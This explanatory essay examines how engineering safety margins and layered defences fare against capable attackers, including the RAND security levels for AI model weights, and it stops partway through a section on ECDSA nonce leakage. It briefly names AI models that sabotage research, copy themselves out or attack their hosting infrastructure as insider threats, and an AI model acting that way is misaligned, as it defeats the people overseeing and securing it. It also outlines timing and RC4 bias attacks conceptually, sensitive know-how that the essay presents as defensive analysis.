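# How safety margins and defence in depth hold up against highly capable adversaries

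## Safety margins, layered defences and the threats they were sized for

A safety margin is the gap between the conditions engineers expect a system to face and the conditions at which it fails. Defence in depth uses several protections, or layers, in succession, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Most hazardous technologies rely on both. A bridge can carry more than its heaviest traffic, and a nuclear reactor has metal cladding round its fuel, a steel vessel round the core and a concrete building round the vessel. Engineers developed these methods mostly to protect against wear, bad weather, faulty parts and human error. People who guard weapons and computers also use them against thieves and spies. In the past few years, AI companies have started to plan for attackers with the resources of a major state, and for AI systems that might attack the computers they run on. Such opponents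 differ from wear and weather in ways that change how much protection a margin or a layer provides.

### How engineers size a margin

Engineers usually state the reserve as a safety factor, the strength of a system divided by the load they expect it to bear. With a factor of 2, a bridge should by calculation resist twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. A safety margin in the strict sense is an added amount rather than a multiple, such as the minimum distance that controllers keep between aircraft in flight. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term "safety factor" to a manual of mechanics that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

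Today's safety factors vary widely between industries. American and European airworthiness rules set the factor for large aeroplanes at 1.5, which is low because extra weight burns fuel on every flight. The industry compensates with strict control of materials, regular inspection and tests that load whole airframes far beyond normal service. Wire-rope slings for lifting commonly have a factor of 5, and the European standard for passenger lifts requires 12 where three or more ropes drive the car. Ropes need a larger margin because they bend over pulleys thousands of times, take a jerk at each start, and can break strand by strand on the inside, where inspectors don't see the damage. The European building codes apply separate factors to loads and materials. A designer multiplies the building's own weight by 1.35 but the load of people and furniture by 1.5, because that load is harder to predict.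 The designer also divides the strength of concrete by 1.5 but that of reinforcing steel by only 1.15, because concrete varies more.

The size of a safety factor partly reflects how much the designers don't know. Hansson reports that in standard accounts of structural mechanics, the factor covers five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than expected, errors in the theory of how the part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error, for instance in the design. Engineers can often put probabilities on loads and materials, but they have too little data on the rare extremes, which matter most. Two probability curves often fit the test results equally well in the middle but can differ widely at the extremes. Flawed theory, unknown mechanisms and human error are more difficult to quantify, because it is hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the chance that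 it is itself wrong.

Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities of a danger are known, and of uncertainty when the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes, are unknown. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 principles from the safety literature into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argued that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes important parts of these methods easier to understand. A safety factor, for example, gives some protection against dangers that no one has listed.

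The best reason to hope that safety margins would also help against a clever attacker is that an attack nobody has thought of resembles an unknown failure mechanism, which a generous reserve might absorb. The weakness of this analogy is that an attacker, unlike a natural mechanism, can look for places where the reserve is thin. Hansson asks whether a designer's duty extends to "malevolent use" by criminals or terrorists, but leaves that question open in order to study what safety means. The five sources of failure do not explicitly include someone who studies the structure first.

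### From walls to reactors to networks

Builders of fortresses did have such people in mind. The fifth-century land walls of Constantinople put a moat, an outer wall and a higher inner wall in an attacker's way, so that troops who crossed one obstacle stood under fire from the next. Depth here bought time and made each advance expensive. The land walls withstood siege after siege until Ottoman cannon breached them in 1453. (The crusaders who took the city in 1204 had attacked the weaker sea walls instead.)

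Nuclear engineers took up the idea for another purpose. Three engineers at the French utility EDF, Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, date its arrival in reactor safety to the 1960s and early 1970s. The fullest classic statement is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote and which engineers know as INSAG-10. In the early scheme, which had three levels, the safety margin was itself the first: conservative design that left room between expected operating conditions and the failure of equipment. Control systems came next, and then engineered features to contain an accident. The meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 pushed designers to plan for severe accidents and for emergencies outside the fence. INSAG-10 has five levels,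 and if one fails the next comes into play:

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
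| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures, accident management |
| 5 | Limit the radiological harm of a large release | Emergency response outside the site |

The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels of defence, and Veneau and colleagues hold that the 2011 Fukushima accidents confirmed the merits of defence in depth.

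The levels of defence in the IAEA's INSAG-10 are meant first to compensate for human and component failures. Early designers chose which accidents to plan for by estimating, from general industrial experience, how often they happen. INSAG-10 treats the independence of the levels as a key element, and it singles out fire, flooding and earthquakes because one such event can both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. For a few events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, independent levels may not be feasible. INSAG-10 then recommends precautions such as careful choice of materials, inspection and additional margin, so margins and layered defences can partly substitute for each other.

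James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, created the best-known model of layered protection, in which each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. Some holes come from slips people make on the day of the accident, and others from decisions designers or managers made long before. The holes open, close and shift, and an accident happens when they briefly line up through every slice. The model does not include anyone who is looking for the holes.

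In computing, defence in depth now means "multiple layers of security controls that provide redundancy in case some controls fail", as the American research organisation RAND (2024) puts it. A company might put a firewall in front of its network, require a hardware key at login, encrypt its disks and monitor its logs for unusual behaviour. The definition is close to the nuclear one, but these controls face an adversary who is trying to make them fail.

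People who guard nuclear sites have noticed that defence in depth transfers awkwardly from reactor safety to security. According to *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, the fences, doors and sensors around a site are not independent layers in the reactor-safety sense. Each serves to detect or delay an intruder, which achieves little unless a response force arrives. Three fences and one guard force may therefore protect a site much less well than four independent layers would.

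### The storm and the burglar

Suppose a house has twenty windows, one of them unlatched. If a storm flings a branch at the house, the branch has about a one in twenty chance of hitting that window. A burglar can try every window, and the nineteen latched ones delay him by a few minutes. If a neighbour disturbs him, he can come back another night, and if the owner latches the last window, the burglar can check the back door.

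The storm causes random failure, meaning failure whose cause does not depend on how the owner protects the house. The burglar is an adversary, an opponent who observes the protections and acts to defeat them. The average quality of the windows matters in a storm, but a burglar can choose the worst one. Past weather is a fair guide to next year's storm damage, but past break-ins are a poor guide to future ones, because how often people try a trick depends on whether it works. Choosing which accidents to plan for by their frequency is sensible for pumps and valves, but there is no obvious equivalent for burglaries.

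Latches are still useful, because most burglars have little time and modest skill, and many will move on to an easier house. Protection against human attackers has always relied on such limits, and its designers try to write them down.

### Writing the attacker down

A design basis threat is the written description of the attacker that a site must be able to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, includes one in its regulations. The public text describes well-trained and dedicated assailants who may strike in several groups through several entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives and the help of an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs by land and water, and cyber attack. The exact numbers are secret. Under a separate rule, plant owners do not have to protect against attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. The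 commission has also tied the design basis threat to what a private guard force can reasonably handle, which leaves the state responsible for anything larger.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's restrictions. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and had experts score how feasible each one is for attackers of different strength. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each of five classes of attack, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each defence is included from the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against.

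| Class of attack | Roughly comparable to | Budget up to | Independent layers at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for days | $1,000 | No number set |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, for weeks | $10,000 | No number set |
| OC3: crime syndicates, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for months | $1 million | 2 |
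| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, for a year | $10 million | 4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | 8 |

Between OC3 and OC5, the attacker's staff grows a hundredfold and the budget a thousandfold, while the number of defensive layers doubles twice, from two to eight. The higher levels also add many other requirements, up to a completely isolated network for storing the weights. No formula produced the doubling; RAND says its benchmarks came from repeated consultation with experts. It calls for four layers at SL4 because states hold large numbers of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so defenders must expect several controls to fail. RAND's claims about protection also weaken as the levels rise.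 An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In mid-2024 the researchers judged SL5 impossible to achieve. They also point out that strong protection around the main copy of the weights does not prevent theft if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) kept this scheme's five classes of attack and added five parallel levels for protecting research ideas, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The 2024 levels for weights are now called WSL1 to WSL5. Experts in the study rated some attack routes, such as exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs, because these routes depend on mistakes by the defender.

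In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make SL5 reachable by 2028 or 2029. They designed the standard to withstand an attacker with the same 1,000 experts and $1 billion. They count AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, but the first version contains no measures specific to them. They also concede that current methods for detecting malicious content in training data are not enough against sophisticated adversaries.

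All five classes measure the attacker in people, time and money, but AI may make skill depend less on those resources. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, warns that AI models will increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. If so, $10,000 might soon buy what the table puts at $1 million. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects, and the study of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, so their call for more such testing deserves some caution.

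One view is that margins and layers lose their value against an opponent far more capable than the one they were sized for, because such an opponent can find a weakness in every one of them, and more protection of the same kind adds only expense. Some of the experts RAND interviewed came close to this view, claiming that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. The other view is that margins and layers keep their value if engineers build them differently, using protections that do not share weaknesses and including at least one that cannot be outwitted. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes a candidate for this last kind, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, intended to prevent theft even if the other security measures fail.

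## What happens to a margin when an opponent chooses the load

Engineers can turn a safety factor into a chance of failure if they know how much the strength and the load vary. The standard calculation is the stress–strength model, which treats the strength of a part, R, and the load on it, S, as random quantities. The part fails if S turns out larger than R. Suppose that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that neither affects the other. The gap between them, R − S, then follows a bell curve too. Its average is the average strength minus the average load, μR − μS, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(σR² + σS²). Engineers divide the average gap by its spread to get the reliability index:

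β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A batch of steel hooks has an average strength of 150 and carries an average load of 100, each with a standard deviation of 10. The reliability index is then β = 50/√200 = 3.54, and about 2 hooks in 10,000 fail. If both standard deviations double to 20, β drops to 1.77 and almost 4 hooks in 100 fail, although the safety factor is 1.5 in both cases. Aircraft makers can therefore use a low safety factor because they control their materials strictly.

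### An opponent who pulls on the hook

Ordinary users put a load of 100 ± 10 on the hook. An opponent who wants it to break has no reason to stay within that range. Once he chooses the load, its bell curve no longer applies, and only the variation in the hook's strength still protects the owner. If he applies a load of 150, the hook fails half the time.

Perhaps the opponent can pull only to 120. That load is three standard deviations below the hooks' average strength, so a hook picked at random fails with probability 0.00135, or about once in 740 tries. But if the owner has 1,000 hooks and can't stop the opponent from trying them all, the opponent needs only one to fail. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000, which is 0.74.

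| Hooks the opponent can search | Typical (median) strength of the weakest | Chance that the weakest fails at a load of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 102 | almost 1 |

An opponent who can search for weak points tests a system's weakest part rather than its average one, just as a burglar with twenty windows to try needs only the easiest. If the opponent can choose among a million hooks, he can usually break one with a load barely above everyday use.

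The owner can offset the opponent's search by raising the hooks' average strength from 150 to 167. The weakest of 1,000 hooks is then about as safe at a load of 120 as a single random hook was before. An increase of only 11% is enough because a bell curve thins out very quickly at its edges.

This remedy depends on two assumptions, and the first is that strength follows a bell curve even far from its average, where tests provide little data. Suppose instead that one hook in 2,000 has a hidden crack that halves its strength. A batch of 1,000 has a 39% chance of containing at least one cracked hook. Raising the average strength to 167 doesn't help, because a cracked hook would still break at about 83, so the owner would do better to find the cracks.

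The second assumption is that the opponent can't pull harder than 120. Physics often limits the load on a hook or bridge, but an attacker on a computer chooses the inputs, and some inputs are far outside what the designers expected. Attackers have corrupted data in memory chips with access patterns that ordinary programs rarely produce, and weak players have beaten very strong Go programs by steering them into positions the programs misjudge.

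In software, it is often unclear what the load is. In *Margin in Software Systems*, the computer scientist Regehr allows talk of a margin only where someone can quantify the greatest expected load and show that the system still works beyond it. A web server can have such a margin against heavy traffic, but not against a single malformed message that gives the sender control. Regehr would like his browser to come with an estimate that at most 25 exploitable buffer overflows (flaws that let overlong input overwrite neighbouring memory) remain, and a design that stays secure with up to 70 of them. Without such a design, security depends on whether defenders find the flaws before attackers do.

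### One attacker, one bug

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) considers a small attacker and a huge defender searching the same software for bugs. Anderson supposes that a product the size of Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing, so testers find an average of one bug per thousand hours. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who protects the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

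After a year, Paddy has found one bug. Anderson says Brian has found 100,000, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them, but his inputs give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes his point stronger. Brian has tested ten thousand times as much as Paddy and has still almost certainly missed the bug Paddy will use.

If a system has N bugs that each appear on average once in T hours of testing, an attacker needs about T/N hours to find any one of them. A defender needs about 0.69 × T hours for an even chance of finding a particular one. The defender therefore needs about 0.69 × N times as long as the attacker, however well hidden the individual bugs are. For a million bugs, that is about 690,000 times as long. Brian, the defender, would need 69 years to reach even odds of finding the first bug that Paddy, the attacker, found, and by then Paddy would have found 68 more.

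Anderson concluded that an attacker of very moderate means can break anything large and complex, provided it has enough bugs that different testers find different ones. His calculation also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, that any one is enough for a break-in, and that each repair removes only one.

Anderson considered the possibility that only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy, the attacker, would then need 100,000 hours, or a hundred helpers, but this is still only a hundredth of Brian's yearly effort. Anderson also considered that one repair might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) eliminates a whole class of overflows. This helps, but by the same formula, removing half of the bugs only doubles the attacker's search time.

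The last option is to make the security-critical part so small that it contains few bugs. If only 100 remain, an attacker needs 10 million hours to find one, which would take Paddy 10,000 years on his own. Brian would find only about one bug a year, so his safety would come almost entirely from the scarcity of bugs rather than from his repairs. Anderson thought in 2001 that such a small core was unlikely to arrive soon, because it would make applications harder to write and so put developers off the platform.

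The result also changes if some bugs are easier to find than others. Suppose that 1,000 of the million bugs are a thousand times easier to find than the rest. In his first year, Paddy can expect to find one easy bug and one hard one. Brian will almost certainly find the same easy bug within the year, since in 10 million hours he would find it ten times on average. His chance of finding Paddy's hard bug is still 1%. A large defender can therefore find and fix the easy bugs, which stops attackers who rely on them, but an attacker who can also find hard bugs loses only part of his supply. Brian's greater effort is enough to stop Paddy only if nearly all the usable bugs are easy.

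### The O-rings and the safety factor of three

A defender who can't count the remaining weaknesses may try to judge the margin from experience. If every past attack failed, or got only part of the way, the system seems to have strength in reserve. The physicist Richard Feynman criticised this kind of reasoning in a case that involved no attacker.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, and its crew of seven died, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, engineers had found that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials compared the two depths and claimed a safety factor of three.

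In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, Feynman called this a strange use of the term. He gave the example of a bridge on which a beam cracks one-third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it never had a safety factor of three. The factor is a reserve for the unexpected, so a crack under the expected load means the design has already failed. The designers of the boosters had not meant the O-rings to erode at all.

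Nobody understood why erosion was deep on some flights and absent on others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one. NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data, and some of the data points lay at twice the predicted value. That scatter alone could turn a predicted one-third of the radius into two-thirds, which cuts the supposed safety factor from 3 to 1.5. Gas had also leaked past rings that were only partly eroded or not eroded at all, so depth of erosion was the wrong measure of how close a ring was to failing. In terms of the stress–strength model, the officials had one observed load and one measured strength but not the spread of either, so they could not calculate β.

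Feynman found a similar decline in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule required sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. NASA eventually set the limit for certain turbine blades at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, a time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Some then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

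Past success is even weaker evidence of safety when there is an opponent. Feynman compared the shuttle flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The odds in Russian roulette are the same each time, but an opponent can wait for conditions that make failure more likely. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, after the cold had stiffened its rubber seals, and a saboteur who understood the seals would have waited for such weather.

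An attacker can wait for a weak moment just as he can search for a weak hook. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who strikes only on days when his chance of success is above some threshold. Suppose each day's chance is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An attack on a random day succeeds half the time, but an attacker who waits for a chance of at least 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time and waits only ten days on average.

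### Whether an attack has a probability

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to divide billions of dollars among possible defences, so it became a practical question whether analysts could treat attacks like accidents. The department adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method with roots in the study of reactor accidents. Analysts draw a tree of possible events, put a probability on each branch and multiply the probabilities along each path. A common short form is Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does.

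In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations between its three terms. An attacker is more likely to choose a target that is vulnerable and valuable, so the terms rise together, and multiplying their separate averages misses this. He also argued that a defender can't use scores from the formula to work out how best to divide a budget. An attacker's choice depends on what he learns, and experts asked to estimate the probability of that choice can be wrong.

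The US National Research Council reached a similar view in 2008, when it reviewed the department's assessment of 28 biological agents. Experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions much as they would to a storm. The council held that the analysis should produce the probability of an opponent's choice instead of taking it as an input. It also found mathematical errors and advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected them. The council considered probability theory suited to the task, but it opposed relying only on experts' guesses about what an intelligent opponent would decide.

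Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that every probability depends on what the person stating it currently knows, and that in this respect terrorism presents "no fundamental difference" from natural hazards or engineered systems. The argument is serious because a defender who has to spend a budget this year can't wait for certainty about an enemy's plans, and a probability can express ignorance about a person as well as about the weather.

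Brown and Cox replied with small invented cases in which the attacker, unlike a storm, can respond to the defender's predictions. In one, the attacker learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks. He avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. He picks the middle one, so the attacks that the defender ranked as most likely never happen. In another case, the attacker trusts the defender's ranking and chooses whatever it lists as most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then predict his choice equally well.

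Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can do his own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, a defender using a conventional assessment expects B and spends the whole budget on protecting its target.

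Now let the attacker test plan B in advance and switch to A if B would fail. Brown and Cox calculate that defending only B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. Their numbers also give the expected deaths for the other cases (if both plans would work, the attacker chooses A):

| Defence | Attacker can test neither plan | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
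|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Defending only B is the best choice if the attacker can't test his plans, but a poor one if he can. Brown and Cox suggest that better information might sometimes reduce the threat, because an attacker who learns that a plan would fail may call it off. Their example gives little support for this, because the plans the attacker calls off would have failed anyway, and research raises his overall chance of success from 60% to 72%.

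Records of earlier attacks can also mislead. In another of their examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so type A appears to need the extra protection. But elite attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks, and ordinary ones nearly all of type B. Within each group, B was about twice as likely to succeed as A. If stronger protection against A pushed attackers towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

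All of these examples are hypothetical. One is enough to refute the claim that attackers and storms can be treated the same way, but the examples don't measure how much money the department misdirected. Brown also had a stake in the argument because he had helped develop the main alternative. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) still considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable framework for breaking risk into parts. The critics have the better case on the narrower point that an attack probability doesn't stay fixed when the defender acts on it.

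### Defending against the worst attack

The main alternative is for the defender to assume that the attacker will see the defences and choose the most damaging attack, and then to pick the defences that limit that damage the most. The defender doesn't need to predict which attack will come. Mathematicians call this rule minimax because it minimises a maximum. In the table above, a defender following it would split the budget, because the worst case is then 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for defending only B.

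Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, built a version for bioterrorism. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, sets out its three stages. The defender first chooses a set of investments d, such as stocks of vaccine. The attacker observes them and chooses an attack a. The defender then limits the harm with whatever response m the earlier investments allow. The defender looks for the d that solves

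min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

This calculation doesn't require estimating how likely the attacker is to choose each attack. The result also holds for attackers with other aims, because they can't do more than the maximum damage either. Experts still have to estimate the damage from each attack, so the method removes only some of the guesswork.

Planning for a clever opponent can weaken protection against accidents. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) proved in *Nature plays with dice* that, for a simple class of problems, the best defence against chance concentrates resources where they have the most effect, while the best defence against an opponent spreads them to protect the most vulnerable sites. Suppose an attack or accident would cause damage of 100 at one site and 80 at another. The defender has five units of protection, each of which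 reduces the damage by 10 at the first site or by 5 at the second. If an accident is equally likely at either site, all five units should go to the first, which leaves damage of 50 and 80, or 65 on average. An opponent would then strike the second site and cause 80. Giving three units to the first site and two to the second leaves damage of 70 at both. This raises the average damage from an accident from 65 to 70, but lowers the damage an opponent can cause from 80 to 70.

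Taken literally, the minimax rule could also lead a government to spend most of its money defending against a terrible attack that nobody can carry out. The model by Brown and colleagues prevents this by limiting the attacker's money and technology. These limits serve the same purpose as a design basis threat. If the real attacker has more skill than the model allows, the calculated worst-case damage is too low. The calculation also covers only the attacks that someone has listed, and an unlisted attack can do more damage than the supposed worst case.

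Brown and Cox therefore recommend putting less effort into guessing where the risk is greatest and more into resilience, the ability to keep working under disruption or recover quickly afterwards. A power grid that can restore supply within hours is a less attractive target for any method of attack, including ones nobody has foreseen. This helps only where recovery is possible, and a company can't undo the loss once someone has copied its model weights.

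## How repetition turns a tiny advantage into a break

An attacker who can't find a weak point or a weak moment can still gain from repetition. Even if a single attempt lets the attacker guess part of a secret only slightly better than by tossing a coin, the attacker can recover the whole secret by combining the results of enough attempts. Researchers have recovered a web server's private key from timing differences of about 0.05%.

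### From a slight lean to near certainty

Cryptographers measure such a leak by its advantage, the amount by which an attacker's chance of a correct guess exceeds blind guessing. If the secret is one bit, a 0 or a 1, blind guessing is right half the time. An attacker who is right with probability 1/2 + ε has an advantage of ε. (Some textbooks define advantage as twice this number, which changes the constants below but not the argument.)

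Suppose an attacker is right 51% of the time, so ε = 0.01. He makes n observations, draws a guess from each and goes with the majority. On average, the right guesses outnumber the wrong ones by 2εn, but luck typically moves this lead up or down by about √n. After 100 observations, the expected lead is 2 and the typical effect of luck is 10, so the majority is unreliable. After 2,500, both are 50. After 23,000, the expected lead is 460 and the typical effect of luck is only about 150, because the lead grows in proportion to n and the effect of luck in proportion to √n.

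An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough. For the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, the chance of falling short of the expected value by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Count a right guess as 1 and a wrong guess as 0. The expected average is then 1/2 + ε, and the majority can be wrong only if the average falls short by at least ε. This gives

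chance of a wrong majority ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The attacker wants this chance to be no larger than some small number δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

| Advantage ε | Observations for an error of 1 in 100 | Observations for an error of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 690 |
| 0.01 | 23,000 | 69,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 million | 6.9 million |
| 0.0001 | 230 million | 690 million |

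These numbers are on the generous side. For an advantage of 0.01 and an error of 1 in 100, about 13,500 observations would do.

An attacker whose advantage is ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many observations to be equally reliable. But with only three times as many observations, he can cut his chance of getting a bit wrong from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. This matters because keys have many bits. With a 1 in 100 chance of error per bit, his copy of a 1,000-bit key will contain about ten errors, whereas at 1 in a million the whole copy is almost certainly correct.

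### Timing a server from half a mile away

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) introduced the idea of recovering keys from running times and explained how to do it. RSA is a widely used encryption method in which the computer raises each incoming number to a secret power. Simple software works through this secret exponent bit by bit and does an extra multiplication for each bit that is 1. The time this multiplication takes depends slightly on the incoming number.

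An attacker who knows the incoming numbers and the total times can guess one bit, calculate how long that step would have taken for each number and subtract this from the total time. The remaining times vary less if the guess is right, because he has removed part of the real variation, and more if it is wrong, because he has subtracted unrelated numbers. He keeps the better guess and moves on to the next bit with the same measurements. He can also spot a mistake, because after a wrong guess no later step fits the timings.

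Kocher treated the problem as finding a signal in noise. On a 120 MHz Pentium computer, a full calculation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a millisecond. With 250 measurements, comparing the variation picked the right guess over a wrong one in 88% of trials.

*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) showed that ordinary web servers were vulnerable to timing attacks. Many people had still thought they were safe, because a busy machine does so many things at once that the timings blur. The attack targeted OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many web servers use, on a server in another building about half a mile from the attacking computer, behind three routers and several switches.

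An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers. In OpenSSL, the time to decrypt a number changed abruptly as the number passed a multiple of one of these primes. Brumley and Boneh could therefore use decryption times to tell whether a number was above or below the prime, and so learn the prime one bit at a time. They needed only half of its bits, because a known algebraic method supplied the rest. Each bit took 5,600 queries, because they timed the same number repeatedly to remove network noise and timed several hundred neighbouring numbers to enlarge the signal. After about 1.4 million queries and two hours, they had the server's 1,024-bit private key. For one key, some bits remained unclear until they doubled the number of neighbours.

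### A cipher with slightly loaded dice

RC4 is a cipher that generates a stream of bytes, the keystream, and combines each one with a byte of the message. All 256 possible byte values should be equally common in the keystream, but some appear slightly too often. If a browser sends the same message many times, an eavesdropper can count how often each encrypted byte value appears and infer the message.

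The number of copies the attacker needs depends on the size of the bias. Suppose a value should appear with probability p but appears with probability p(1 + q). In n copies the surplus is npq and random variation is about √(np), so n must be at least on the order of 1/(pq²). The second byte of the RC4 keystream is 0 twice as often as it should be, so p = 1/256, q = 1 and n is in the hundreds. Virus Bulletin's *'NOMORE' attack makes RC4 a little weaker again* (2015) gives a few thousand copies for near certainty. In most of the next 250 bytes q is nearer 1/256, and n rises to about 17 million. Certain pairs of neighbouring bytes are also too common throughout the keystream. For these p is 1/65,536 and q is again 1/256, so n is about 4 billion.

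In *On the Security of RC4 in TLS* (2013), AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues turned these biases into attacks on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. About half of all TLS traffic used RC4 at the time. Their main target was the cookie, a short text that the browser sends with every request so that a website can recognise a logged-in user. Anyone who copies it can log in as that user.

AlFardan and colleagues found that a simple majority vote often fails against RC4. At many positions, another keystream value is at least as common as 0, which earlier researchers had assumed was the most common. The vote then gives the wrong answer, and more data would only make the attacker more confident in it. The team instead measured how often every value occurs, using about 18 trillion random keys, and chose the message that best fit the whole pattern. In simulations, about 14 billion encryptions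 were enough to recover a 16-byte cookie in all 128 trials. They estimated that collecting that many would take some 2,000 hours and did not consider the attack a practical threat, but they warned that it would be dangerous to assume nobody would improve it.

Two years later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2015), in *All Your Biases Belong to Us*, cut the time to 75 hours, with a 94% chance of success. They needed only 1.2 billion encryptions, about a twelfth as many, partly because they added a second kind of bias to the first. They also used statistics only to narrow the cookie down to about 8 million candidates, which the attack then tries in under seven minutes, according to their website RC4 NOMORE. Generating traffic faster cut the time by another factor of 2.6. Against real devices, the attack took 52 hours.

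RC4's safety margin against both attacks was the number of encryptions an attacker had to collect, not the length of its 128-bit key, which was far too long to find by brute force. Better statistical methods reduced that number without any change to the cipher. Browser makers then disabled RC4, and by October 2017 fewer than 1% of connections used it.

### Less than one bit per signature

ECDSA is a common digital signature method. For each signature, the signer uses a secret number called a nonce, which is normally generated at random. Anyone who learns a single nonce can calculate the signer's long-term key. In *LadderLeak*, Aranha, Novaes and colleagues (2020) found that several versions of OpenSSL leaked only the top bit of each nonce, and an attacker could not determine even that bit with certainty. Most earlier attacks had needed at least two bits of each nonce.

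Since every nonce is new, the attacker can't take a majority vote on its value. But every signature gives an equation that links its nonce to the same long-term key. If the attacker picks out signatures whose nonces have the same top bit, those nonces all lie in one half of the range. The attacker can then test candidate keys, because the right key yields nonces that lean towards that half, while a wrong key yields nonces spread over the whole range.

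Slides by Aranha and colleagues give the number of signatures for two elliptic curves, the mathematical structures that ECDSA operates on. The times below are for the main search in the first round of the calculation.

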